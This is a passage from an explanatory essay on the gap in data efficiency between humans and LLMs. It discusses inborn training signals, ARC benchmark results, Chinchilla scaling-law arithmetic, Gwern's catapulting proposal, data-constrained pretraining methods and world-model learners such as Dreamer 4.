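Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher who now runs Convergent Research, thinks evolution stored something more compact than knowledge, namely loss functions (the formulas for the error that training reduces) and reward functions (which score behaviour). Pretraining uses one simple loss function, which penalises an LLM for giving the actual next token a low probability. In Patel's December 2025 interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone suggests that the brain has many specialised loss functions, which evolution switches on in different areas at different ages, and which together would work like a curriculum. Patel adds that a reward function can be a single line of code, so a genome would have room for thousands.

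An obvious problem is that much of what a modern child needs to learn didn't exist when the human brain evolved. Marblestone's answer comes from Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who divides the brain into a mostly fixed "steering" part and a "learning" part. Suppose the steering part has a crude detector that triggers a flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards the body. Another group of neurons learns to predict the flinch from whatever the rest of the brain is representing. As the child learns more about the world, those neurons can come to respond to the word "spider". The inborn signal can then guide learning about things that are not encoded in the genome.

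*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone's essay in Asterisk, gives some evidence for this. A 2023 study found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes places most of the steering part. Inborn circuits probably need distinct cell types so that the right neurons connect, whereas a general learning network can reuse the same few types. In songbirds, certain neurons signal whether a note was closer to or further from the tutor's song. These corrective signals stop when the bird sings to a mate.

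This makes inborn training signals plausible, but it doesn't yet show that they explain human sample efficiency. The hypothalamus could have many cell types simply because it controls many inborn reflexes and drives. Songbirds show that a brain can generate its own training signal for one skill, but people learn subjects as varied as chemistry and tax law. Marblestone calls his emphasis on loss functions a "personal hunch", and the essay describes Byrnes's theory as "far from validated in its details". Marblestone also takes other explanations seriously. The brain may have a better architecture or a different learning rule, or the cortex may be able to predict any part of its input from any other part, whereas an LLM natively predicts only the next token.

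A direct test would be to train identical networks on the same data with and without such signals and compare how much data each needs. If the signals made a large difference, the human advantage would come from a better way of training rather than from a larger store of facts. That would encourage engineers, because whatever evolution supplied fits into less than a gigabyte. It could still be hard to find, since short programs aren't necessarily easy to discover and evolution had hundreds of millions of years to search.

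### What pretraining gives an LLM

An LLM gets its prior knowledge from pretraining, so a fairer comparison with an educated adult starts after pretraining. A current model can often use an invented notation correctly after seeing one worked example. It can usually write working code for an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the documentation once. During such in-context learning, the text changes the network's internal activity but not the weights, which pretraining has set so that this activity captures the pattern to follow.

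This fits the idea that priors make learning fast, as does Frank's observation that models trained on human amounts of language could not learn in context. But an invented notation usually stands for familiar ideas, so the model may have to learn little more than which symbol means what. Similarly, an adult learning a new word for a zebra doesn't have to learn what an animal is.

The puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) are meant to require more than that. Each one shows two to four pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation, and the solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid. The rule might be to reflect a shape or let blocks fall. Solvers get two attempts, and an answer with even one wrong cell is marked incorrect. The puzzles are static and don't respond to the solver.

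Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) point out in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* that the puzzles are inherently visual, although most researchers had treated them as a language problem and turned the grids into text for LLMs. They built VARC, a vision model with 18 million weights and no pretraining on text or photographs. They trained it on 400 puzzles, with about 1,000 extra examples of each. For every new puzzle, VARC trained briefly on the two to four given pairs, plus flipped, rotated and recoloured copies. The table compares its results with those of LLMs and people as of November 2025.

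| Solver | ARC-1 | ARC-2, a harder set |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5 | 44.0% | 1.9% |
| Grok 4, with reasoning | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| A custom system using Grok 4 | 79.6% | 29.4% |
| VARC, one model | 54.5% | 8.3% |
| VARC, several models combined | 60.4% | 11.1% |
| Average person | 60.2% | no figure |
| Best human result | 98.0% | 100.0% |

LLMs have improved a great deal since then, so the table is more useful for understanding the puzzles than for ranking current models. Building assumptions about vision into VARC raised its score on ARC-1 by 27.7 percentage points, about half of its total. The changes were encoding two-dimensional position, treating small patches of the grid as units, and training on shifted and enlarged copies. People bring such assumptions to the puzzles without noticing, so a person's quick success on ARC partly reflects good eyesight and years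 of watching objects move, and an LLM's failure needn't mean that it is slow to learn rules.

But vision is only part of the difficulty. The best LLM systems of the time scored higher than VARC, and their lead was proportionally larger on ARC-2. VARC also needed hundreds of thousands of training examples from the same family of puzzles, while a person can attempt a puzzle after seeing two examples. Hu and colleagues show that a small model can do well on ARC with the right priors, so ARC is a poor way to measure learning ability separately from what the learner already knows.

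### Learning one more skill

Patel argues that even if pretraining makes up for everything people inherit through evolution, pretrained models still need a great deal of data for each further skill. He says that AI companies pay at least hundreds of experts per skill to write sample answers, set marking criteria and explain their reasoning, whereas an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language. Firms that supply this expert data advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, write realistic legal reviews of mergers, or draft market research. The industry earns billions of dollars a year.

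That example is weaker than the argument around it, because a model can often write a little code in an unfamiliar language if the manual is in its context window. The amount of data companies buy also doesn't show how much a model needs, because they spread the cost over so many sessions that they have little reason to look for the smallest set that would work. They also want a product that handles thousands of customers' odd cases without instructions, which is more than anyone expects of a new employee. A lawyer who learns to review mergers quickly has already been through law school and had years of correction from colleagues, while a pretrained model has mostly read about such work.

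These replies lower Patel's ratio but don't remove the problem. If a manual and a few examples were enough for reliable professional work, companies could save most of the money they spend on experts. A session is also too short for skills that take people months of practice. Han and McClelland's chess lesson supports Patel on a smaller scale, since their fine-tuned models learned more slowly than people even after pretraining.

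That difference is much smaller than Patel's account of hundreds of experts would suggest, but judging five chess players is also a very different task from reviewing a merger. A better test would give a pretrained model and a group of new graduates the same unfamiliar job, manuals and feedback, then count the corrections each needed before working reliably.

### How much priors explain

Prior knowledge may explain most of the gap in simple video games. DDQN was often hundreds or thousands of times less efficient than people, and EMPA's combination of built-in assumptions, exploration and planning removed nearly all of that difference. Dubey's masked games suggest that priors explain a smaller share of the gap, but players could still use many of their priors in those games.

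Among learners who already have an education, the gap depends on how the model learns. In the chess lesson, models needed fewer repetitions than people when they learned in context, but there was a gap of a factor of 3.5 when learning had to change the weights. Nobody has a comparable figure for professional skills, where Patel's evidence suggests the gap could be much larger.

First-language learning is the hardest case for prior knowledge to explain. LLMs train on at least ten thousand times as much language as a person hears and reads, and knowledge stored in a 0.8-gigabyte genome can hardly account for that difference. Inborn learning rules or training signals might, but then people would be ahead because they learn better, which the prior-knowledge explanation was meant to rule out. Some of the difference also exists because LLMs learn far more than one language and one person's knowledge,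 and some may exist because the brain is much larger.

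## Testing whether model size explains the gap

The human brain has far more connections than any known LLM has parameters, and larger models generally learn more from each token. People may need less data than LLMs simply because their brains are bigger. If so, engineers could close the gap by making today's models larger. Scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size and amount of training data, can be used to estimate roughly how much of the gap could be due to size.

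### Synapses and parameters

Common estimates put the number of synapses in a human brain at 100 to 150 trillion. Developers of the strongest LLMs keep their sizes secret, so outsiders have to guess. Patel assumes about 5 trillion parameters. Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates about 10 trillion for 2026, based on how large a model current AI chips could run at an acceptable speed. On these figures, the brain has 10 to 30 times as many synapses as the strongest LLMs have parameters.

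Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to estimate models' sizes from what they know. A model can't work out the founding year of an obscure university by reasoning, so its score on such questions should depend on how much it can store. Li measured how the scores of open models varied with their known sizes, then used that relationship to estimate the sizes of closed models. An early version of the paper estimated 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 5.3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. They found that Li's code had raised negative scores to zero, which inflated the scores of small models, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion. They took the drop as evidence that the method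 was fragile and did not take 1.5 trillion to be the right figure. Li's revised version gives only ranges, which extend about threefold in either direction.

It is also unclear how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse. In 2021 Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to reproduce the output of a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, and they needed five to eight layers to do it well. According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, their seven-layer network had 9.2 million parameters, although a four-layer network did nearly as well. If each of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons were equivalent to 9.2 million parameters, matching the whole brain would take nearly $10^{18}$ parameters, thousands of times its number of synapses.

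That is probably far too many. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) matched the same kind of simulated neuron with only a few thousand parameters, using a model built to work more like a neuron. The average neuron has over 1,000 synapses, so that is a few parameters per synapse. Human neurons may need somewhat more, since *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* found them harder to imitate than rat neurons at every network depth tested. But the number of parameters needed to imitate a neuron doesn't measure how much useful work the neuron does. An exact physical model of a transistor is complicated too, though a computer uses the transistor only as a switch.

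A synapse could also be worth less than one parameter. LLMs remember far more facts than any person despite having fewer parameters than a brain has synapses, so brains may use their synapses less efficiently, or use most of them for something other than storing facts. The calculations below count one synapse as one parameter.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the results and used their findings to design a model called Chinchilla, which gave the law its name:

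$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $L$ is the average loss per token. A loss of $L$ means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among $e^{L}$ equally likely tokens.

$E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can always know how a sentence will continue. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. The third is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

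Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found a mistake in the original constants (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024). They didn't have the data, so they reconstructed 245 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. The original formula fitted these runs poorly and implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for Chinchilla. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the mistake occurred because their fitting program had stopped before reaching the best answer.

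| Constant | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| $\beta$ | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

### What unlimited size would save

Patel uses this law to argue that size can't explain the human advantage. He says that with the Chinchilla constants, even infinitely many parameters would cut the data a model needs only about tenfold. He doesn't show the calculation, but it is short.

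Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations. A model is compute-optimal if no other combination of size and data gives a lower loss for the same amount of calculation. Suppose a developer makes such a model 1% larger and trains it on 1% less data, so that the cost stays the same. The size term falls by about $\alpha$% of its value and the data term rises by about $\beta$% of its value. At the optimum these changes cancel out:

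$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Now let the number of parameters grow without limit. The size term disappears, so the data term can grow to take its place without raising the loss. If $D'$ is the new, smaller amount of data, then

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
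\frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

This gives 8.5 with the original constants and 7.1 with the corrected ones. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the law to a different collection of text, with both exponents at 0.353, which also gives 7.1. Patel's factor of ten is about right, though it slightly overstates the effect of size.

A model only as large as the brain would reduce the data needed by less. With the corrected constants, going from a compute-optimal model with 5 trillion parameters to one with 100 trillion would cut the data needed by a factor of about four, which is very little compared with a gap of at least ten thousandfold.

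But the saving depends on where one starts, and many models are not compute-optimal. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers often train small models on far more text than the formula recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, about 15 trillion in all. For any starting point, the saving is

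$$\frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{A/N^{\alpha}}{B/D^{\beta}}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With the corrected constants, this model's size term is 0.173 and its data term is 0.032, so about 84% of the avoidable loss comes from its small size. A model with unlimited parameters could reach the same loss with 1/166 of the data.

Most of that saving could come from using a larger model, which doesn't require anything brain-like. According to the formula, a model with 34 billion parameters would reach the same loss after 640 billion tokens, 23 times fewer, and would take less computation to train. Increasing the size from there without limit would reduce the data by the usual factor of seven. So part of the gap between people and small LLMs exists because developers chose to train smaller models on more data to save on running costs. Something similar may be true of self-driving cars, since the driving model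 has to fit on the car's computer.

Even the 166-fold saving leaves a need for 90 billion tokens, about 450 times Patel's 200 million for a person.

### A brain-sized model with a person's data

The formula can also estimate how well a brain-sized model ($10^{14}$ parameters) would do with a human amount of text (200 million tokens). The table shows the result.

| Prediction | Original fit | Corrected fit |
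|---|---|---|
| Data saved by unlimited size, compute-optimal model | 8.5-fold | 7.1-fold |
| Data saved by unlimited size, 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens | 78-fold | 166-fold |
| Loss with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 2.02 |
| Loss with $10^{14}$ parameters and 200 million tokens | 3.47 | 3.74 |

On the corrected fit, the brain-sized model would be about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 42 equally likely tokens, compared with 7.5 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The formula predicts the same loss, 3.74, for a model trained on 1.1 billion tokens with only 70 million parameters, the smallest size Hoffmann and colleagues trained. This model would match the brain-sized one despite being over a million times smaller, because it would be trained on about five times as much text.

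The uncertainty about how many parameters a synapse counts for hardly affects this result. At $10^{14}$ parameters, the size term is only 0.007, while the data term is 1.92. Counting each synapse as a thousand parameters would remove most of that 0.007 and leave the rest of the loss unchanged.

So if brains followed the Chinchilla law, their size would explain very little of the human advantage. This supports Patel's view that humans are on a different scaling curve, if the formula holds this far outside the data it was fitted to.

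### How far the formula can be trusted

A model with $10^{14}$ parameters would be about 6,000 times larger than the largest that Hoffmann and colleagues used, and 200 million tokens is one twenty-fifth of their smallest amount of training data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the law describes the original runs well but predicts new runs less accurately the more their compute differs from that of the original runs.

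Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because the formula couldn't match them. These were large models with fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, and some had losses up to 70% higher than models trained with similar compute. The team couldn't tell why. The brain-sized model would have far less data for its size than these runs did, with only one token for every 500,000 parameters. Including the five runs in the fit raises the brain-sized model's predicted loss to 4.1. With ordinary training methods, a real model like this might therefore do even worse than the table suggests.

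The factor of seven also depends on treating size and data as separate terms that are added together. In that form, the data term limits how much a model of any size can get out of the same text. *Skaling* (2026) tested a law in which size and data interact, and that law mostly extrapolated with smaller errors. Such a law would give a different ceiling, which could be higher or lower.

Another limitation is that every model used to fit the Chinchilla law was trained on each piece of text at most once. The amount of data and the number of training steps therefore rose together, and the formula can't separate their effects. A brain can go over the same experience many times, as the network that Raviv and colleagues trained on one child's speech did. Some of the apparent need for more text may be a need for more training on the same text.

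Loss is also an imperfect measure of skill. People reason well even though they predict the next token worse than LLMs do, so requiring a brain-sized model to match an 8-billion-parameter model's loss sets a standard that no human meets. Nesov, too, accepts that much larger models may have advantages that their loss doesn't reflect.

However, a high loss could still rule out many skills if they appear only once the loss falls below some threshold. For example, a model that has barely learned grammar can't follow an argument. The incoherent models that Frank described, trained on human amounts of language, fit this view. But those models were also small, and nobody has checked whether a vastly larger one would need to reach the same loss to acquire the same skills.

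### Networks too large for their data

The essayist Gwern proposes a way that size could matter much more than the Chinchilla law implies. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, which Gwern labels speculative, starts from the observation that LLMs memorise easily but sometimes fail at simple problems, while people forget most of what they read but generalise well. Gwern suggests that this difference comes from how each is trained. In this account, an LLM quickly finds a nearby solution made of memorised facts and statistical shortcuts, and ordinary training never pushes it out of that solution.

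The main precedent is an effect called grokking. Researchers train a small network on an arithmetic problem until it gets every training example right, but it still gets nearly all new examples wrong. If they keep training long enough, the network sometimes starts getting the new examples right too, because it has replaced its memorised answers with a general method. This happens more often with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step and so makes memorised detail harder to keep.

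Gwern wants to produce something similar across a whole language model. The network would have more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, but would train on only about 100 million words of text, filtered to be as varied and unrepetitive as possible. The network's size is meant to provide smooth paths from one solution to another. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, would repeatedly rise very high and then fall. High rates would throw the network out of its current solution (the "catapulting" of the title), and low rates would let it settle into a better one.

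If the proposal worked, the model would look unimpressive for most of its training, remember few facts, and then acquire many skills fairly suddenly. Gwern sees a resemblance to childhood, with its stages, strange errors and lost memories. Patel's calculation would not apply to such a model, because the Chinchilla constants describe models trained in the usual way.

Some of the biological evidence is hard to reconcile with a large role for size, and Gwern lists it among the puzzles to be solved. Among people, brain volume has only a modest effect on intelligence. Children can lose half their brain early in life and still develop surprisingly well, and chimpanzees seem competitive with some humans despite having brains less than a third the size. One possible answer is that a network needs the extra parameters to find a good solution but not to keep it. Gwern expects engineers could prune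 a successful model to a much smaller size. This answer could explain how an adult brain tolerates damage, but not why children who have lost half their brain can still learn so much.

Gwern suggests starting with tests on small networks, which need little compute. One is to hold back the hardest 0.1% of arithmetic problems and see whether catapulting makes a model improve on them faster as training increases, even if its average score is worse. Another is to see whether a small image classifier trained this way resists adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. No other theory predicts that an unusual learning-rate schedule would help much with either, so a large improvement would be informative.

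A failure would be much harder to interpret. Gwern warns that early runs may appear to fail because of bugs, poor settings or too little training, and the theory predicts bad performance until late in a run. A fair test would therefore require everyone to agree beforehand on a training budget and a measure of success.

In the full-sized experiment, a single pass over 100 million words with $10^{14}$ parameters would take about $8\times10^{22}$ operations, a seventh of what Chinchilla used in 2022, though the method might need many passes. Memory would be a more immediate obstacle, because the weights alone would fill about 200 terabytes at two bytes each. Nesov expects hardware to support models with 240 trillion parameters by 2028. Those models would be larger than the brain by a simple count, but developers would presumably train them on as much text as they could find, so their results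 wouldn't show whether size can replace data.

Gwern knows of essentially no research on LLMs with more than 10 trillion parameters trained for this purpose, or on cyclical learning rates in large LLMs. The closest published work tests only part of the idea. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) kept the text fixed and made the models larger. The models eventually overfitted with the usual settings, doing worse on new text as they fitted the training text more closely, but loss kept falling as they grew when weight decay was 30 times stronger than usual. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues also found that strong weight decay reduced the penalty for repeating data by about 70%, and that, past a certain point, developers with little data should use extra compute to train a larger model rather than repeat the text more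 times.

These results support Gwern's claim that very large models can learn from little data if something stops them from memorising it, but they don't show the sudden change to human-like generalisation that the proposal requires. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, loss fell smoothly towards a limit as model size increased, and combining several separately trained models gave a lower limit than enlarging a single model.

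## Training models to learn from less data

Developers had little reason to get more out of the text they had while they could easily collect more. But according to *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the compute used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by only about 3%. Researchers have therefore begun to study how good a model they can train from a fixed amount of text. Some of their experiments use roughly as much text as a person hears and reads while growing up, so they test fairly directly whether engineering can enable models to learn from as little data as people do.

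### Going over the same text again

The smallest change is to train on the same text more than once. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which up to four passes over a text worked nearly as well as the same amount of new text, but the benefit of repetition fell quickly after about 40 passes. Repetition reduces the amount of new text needed but not the computation, because four passes over a text take as much computation as one pass over four times as much text.

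An ordinary model trained repeatedly on the same text eventually memorises it. *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a paper from Stanford, used 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words, which is what Coral would hear by the age of 15. With standard settings, too many passes over the text or too many parameters led to overfitting, and the lowest loss achieved was 3.75. The Chinchilla formula predicts almost the same loss for a brain-sized model with this much text, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because they come from different text collections.

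The team brought the loss well below that by using the much stronger weight decay described earlier and by averaging the predictions of an ensemble, a group of models trained from different random starting weights. Each model learns somewhat different regularities in the text, so the average is better than any one model's predictions. The team estimated that, with both changes, the loss would approach 3.17 as the models became larger and more numerous.

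They measured the saving in data by calculating how much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss. It would need 2.1 times as much text to match their best single model, and 3.75 times as much to match an ensemble of five models. Matching the estimated limit, a loss of 3.17, would take 5.2 times as much, so even with unlimited compute these methods would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about five.

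Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member has to process every token. The team reduced this through distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. They had an ensemble of eight models write new text, then trained a single model, the size of one member, on a mixture of that text and the original. This model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. More surprisingly, a distilled model outperformed its teacher when the teacher was a single model of the same size.

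The paper's largest figure, a 17.5-fold saving in data, probably came partly from better training settings and not only from learning more from each token. The team continued training a pretrained model on mathematical text, and an ensemble that saw 4 billion tokens beat a model that had seen 73 billion. But using smaller batches, so that the weights changed more often, was enough to raise a single model's average score from 30.6% to 34.5% on the same 4 billion tokens. The 73-billion-token model was trained without this change.

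Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found a similar problem with diffusion language models, which learn by filling in randomly hidden tokens. These had seemed to do much better than ordinary LLMs when text was scarce. In a test with 100 million tokens, a diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and an ordinary one 3.88. When both were trained with strong weight decay, which limits memorising, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary one 3.42. Most of the apparent advantage had come from using too little weight decay on the ordinary model.

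Xu and colleagues trained an ordinary model to predict each next token from the intact text and also from a copy with some tokens hidden, which made it harder to rely on memorised details. This is similar to one of Dean's suggestions for getting more out of the same text. Adding this method to strong weight decay gave a small further gain, equivalent to training on about 1.3 times as much text, but required a second run through the network for every batch.

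### Contests with a fixed amount of text

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round of the 100-million-word contest, which drew over 30 entries in 2023. The winners used a network that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. On the contest's tests of grammar and understanding, it beat models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants gave their models easier material first, as parents do with children, but this mostly failed.

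In the 2024 round, the best entry was trained both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next word. The organisers found that entries using more compute tended to score higher, even though everyone had the same limit on text. None of the entries that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models.

These results show that a model can learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. They are weaker evidence about general competence, because the tests mostly involve choosing between sentences or classifying them, which favors networks that process text in both directions.

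Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open contest in next-token prediction. Everyone trains on the same 100 million tokens of web text, about 75 million words, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. Some tracks limit training to 15 minutes, one hour or two hours on eight high-end chips, while another has almost no limit. The first entry, in February 2026, took 47 minutes, cost about $12 and reached a loss of 3.402. By late April, the record in the unlimited track was 3.001, from a run that took 68 hours on 32 chips and used about 350 times as much chip time as the first entry.

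In March, Q Labs announced a tenfold gain in data efficiency. Its ensemble, with 18 billion parameters in total, had matched an ordinary model trained on ten times as much data, a billion tokens. In *q0*, Q Labs researchers Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) raised the gain to 12.9-fold with ensembles that performed better and took less compute.

The researchers repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate during a single run, much as in Gwern's catapulting proposal, and save a copy each time the network settles into a new solution, instead of training every member of the ensemble from scratch. Each new copy also learns from the previous copy's predictions, which are more informative than the text because they give a probability for every token that might have come next, not just the one that did. The researchers then use held-out text to set the weight of each copy's predictions. The best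 combinations include copies that are mediocre on their own but make different mistakes from the rest.

There was no sign of the sudden general improvement that Gwern predicts. When a single run went on for too long, its later copies got worse, and the gains came from combining copies. However, the network had only 1.8 billion parameters, thousands of times fewer than Gwern proposes, so this is only weak evidence about whether the full proposal would work.

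The method uses a great deal of compute. The largest run made 960 passes over the text, while an ordinary model would need to read about 1.29 billion tokens once to reach the same loss. Even ignoring other overheads, that is

$$\frac{960 \times 100\ \text{million}}{1.29\ \text{billion}} \approx 74$$

times as many tokens to process. The returns also diminish quickly. Increasing the number of passes from 256 to 960 raised the gain in data efficiency only from about 12-fold to 12.9-fold.

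Mandal and colleagues report a 16-fold gain on tests of knowledge and common sense, but the scores themselves are modest. The model correctly answered 49% of a set of easy school science questions, most of which have four options. A 13-year-old who had heard a similar number of words would presumably do much better, though the child would also have learned from lessons and everything else they see and do. So even with a gain of more than tenfold over ordinary training, models are still far behind people given the same amount of text.

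### Writing new text from old

Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a method developed by Yang and colleagues, uses the relationships between documents to generate extra training text. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, even when one is a scientific paper and another is code that implements the paper's idea. Yang and colleagues first search the training set for pairs of related documents, then train the model to write the second document of a pair when given the first. Finally, they give the model documents from the whole training set and add the new documents it writes to the training text.

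The model does more than paraphrase. Given a review of coffee houses in San Diego, it wrote an essay on espresso machines and coffee beans. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model has to work out what a document is about before it can write a different one on the same subject, and that the next model learns what the first one worked out by training on the new documents.

Researchers tested the idea on a model with 3 billion parameters. They had 10 billion tokens of real text and compared three ways to use a training budget of 200 billion tokens.

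| Training text | Average score on six question-answering tests |
|---|---|
| 10 billion real tokens, 20 passes | 47.7% |
| 10 billion real tokens, 12.5 passes, plus 75 billion synthetic tokens | 50.0% |
| 200 billion real tokens, one pass | 53.2% |

The synthetic text therefore gave 42% of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have given. In a larger experiment, with 50 billion real tokens and a budget of a trillion, it gave 48%, although the comparison model there had only about ten times as much real text. For a model with 6 billion parameters, the figure was about 60%.

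Recovering 42% of the benefit of 20 times as much text isn't the same as having eight times as much. Scores on such tests tend to rise with the logarithm of the amount of data. If that holds here, the synthetic text was worth about

$$20^{0.42} \approx 3.5$$

times as much real text, and about three times as much in the larger experiment.

The gain could shrink or grow with scale. In the larger experiment, 8.7% of the synthetic documents contained factual errors, down from 15.1% in the smaller one, compared with 1.8% of real documents. But scores on some of the tests had nearly stopped improving with extra data of any kind. Yang and colleagues gave every model the same number of training tokens, but finding the pairs, training the writer and generating billions of tokens took additional compute. They also used a separate, ready-made model to judge which documents were similar, so the improvement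 didn't come entirely from the training text.

### Warming up on cellular automata

A model can also start learning before it sees any text. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained models on meaningless patterns generated by cellular automata. A cellular automaton, such as Conway's Game of Life, is a grid of cells that all change at once at each step, according to a rule about their neighbours. Lee and colleagues used grids of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states, and created a new rule for every sequence by giving a tiny neural network random weights. They discarded sequences that were too regular.

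The model's task was to predict how the grid would continue. Each sequence followed a different rule, so the model had to work out the rule from the earlier steps rather than rely on remembered facts. After training it on 164 million tokens of these sequences, the researchers replaced its input and output layers and started ordinary pretraining.

When the models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 98 billion tokens of web text, the one that had warmed up this way reached the ordinary model's final loss 1.6 times faster. With 1.6 billion parameters, it was 1.3 times faster, so the advantage grew with scale in this experiment. Warming up on text helped less than warming up on the automata, even with nearly ten times as much material (1.6 billion tokens). The effect on reasoning tests was uneven. When the model made 32 attempts at each problem, the share of primary-school mathematics problems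 it solved at least once rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%.

Most of the benefit came from the attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens. When Lee and colleagues reset these layers before pretraining, performance fell more than when they reset any other part of the network. Training on the automata seems to have given the network a general tendency to look for patterns in earlier tokens, which is much of what in-context learning requires.

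In effect, this gives a network a useful prior before it has any experience of language. These models learned faster, whereas the genomic networks of Shuvaev and colleagues had mostly started with better performance without learning any faster. The program that generates the automata is short enough to fit easily into a genome, so the experiment makes it a little more plausible that a small inborn head start could speed up learning. But a factor of 1.6 is tiny compared with the human advantage. More of the same training doesn't necessarily increase the benefit, which peaked at a moderate number of tokens when each cell had ten possible states.

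Unlike the methods above, this one reduces the compute needed as well as the text, because the warm-up adds less than 0.2% to the number of tokens. Nobody has shown whether it also does so for models that train on trillions of tokens.

### Practising inside a learned simulator

The largest reductions in the experience needed for learning come from systems that aren't LLMs. These systems learn a world model, a simulator that predicts what will follow from an action, and use it to practise or plan. A system can learn how its environment behaves from a few real attempts, then try out thousands of actions in the simulator.

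Wang and colleagues' EfficientZero V2 (2024) does this for Atari video games, among other tasks. Before each move, it uses its world model to look ahead along several promising lines of play. It also reanalyzes old games with its latest model and trains on the results. After two hours of play on each game, its median score was 1.29 and its mean was 2.43, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the score of a human tester.

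It beat the human reference on most of the games but did badly on some, especially those in which a player has to do many things right before scoring any points. A program without people's prior knowledge may never find a reward to learn from, and looking ahead in a simulator helps little if the program hasn't learned what to look for.

Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap published in 2025, learned to play Minecraft without interacting with the game. Its world model trained on about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing, and the system then improved by trial and error inside that model. Obtaining diamonds takes thousands of correct actions in a row, and Dreamer 4 was the first system to do it after learning from recordings alone. It outperformed an earlier approach that used about 100 times as much data, though it obtained diamonds in fewer than 1% of attempts.

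Recordings that include players' key presses and mouse movements are much scarcer than plain video. Dreamer 4's world model learned most of what it needed about the effects of actions even when only 100 of its 2,500 hours of video included these inputs. This suggests that a system could learn how the world works from ordinary video and then need only a little data about its own controls. But 2,500 hours is 156 days of watching for 16 hours a day, far more than a person needs to learn the game.

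Byrnes, the AI safety researcher, objects to calling such systems as efficient as people. His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess over some 40 million games against itself. If AlphaZero could have learned the rules from 100 real games and played the rest "in its head", Byrnes would find that interesting, but he would still consider the 40 million games an important fact about how it learns. He argues that people can't do anything similar, because replaying a game mentally leaves little attention for anything else and so uses up time they could have spent on new experience. He considers repeated passes over the same text beside the point for the same reason.

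One reply is that the brain may run most of its simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, which Byrnes doesn't find plausible. There is some evidence of fast replay in rats. When they sleep, cells in the hippocampus repeat the sequence of a route up to about 20 times faster than the rat ran it. But even if a person's brain replayed experience at that speed for eight hours every night, it would add only 160 hours of practice to a 16-hour day, multiplying the person's experience by about ten rather than by thousands.

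Byrnes therefore has a good case that these systems don't learn the way people do. But his objection matters less to the question of how much further they can improve. An engineer who is short of driving data or medical records cares about how much real data a system needs, and Byrnes agrees that simulated practice is useful when real data is scarce.

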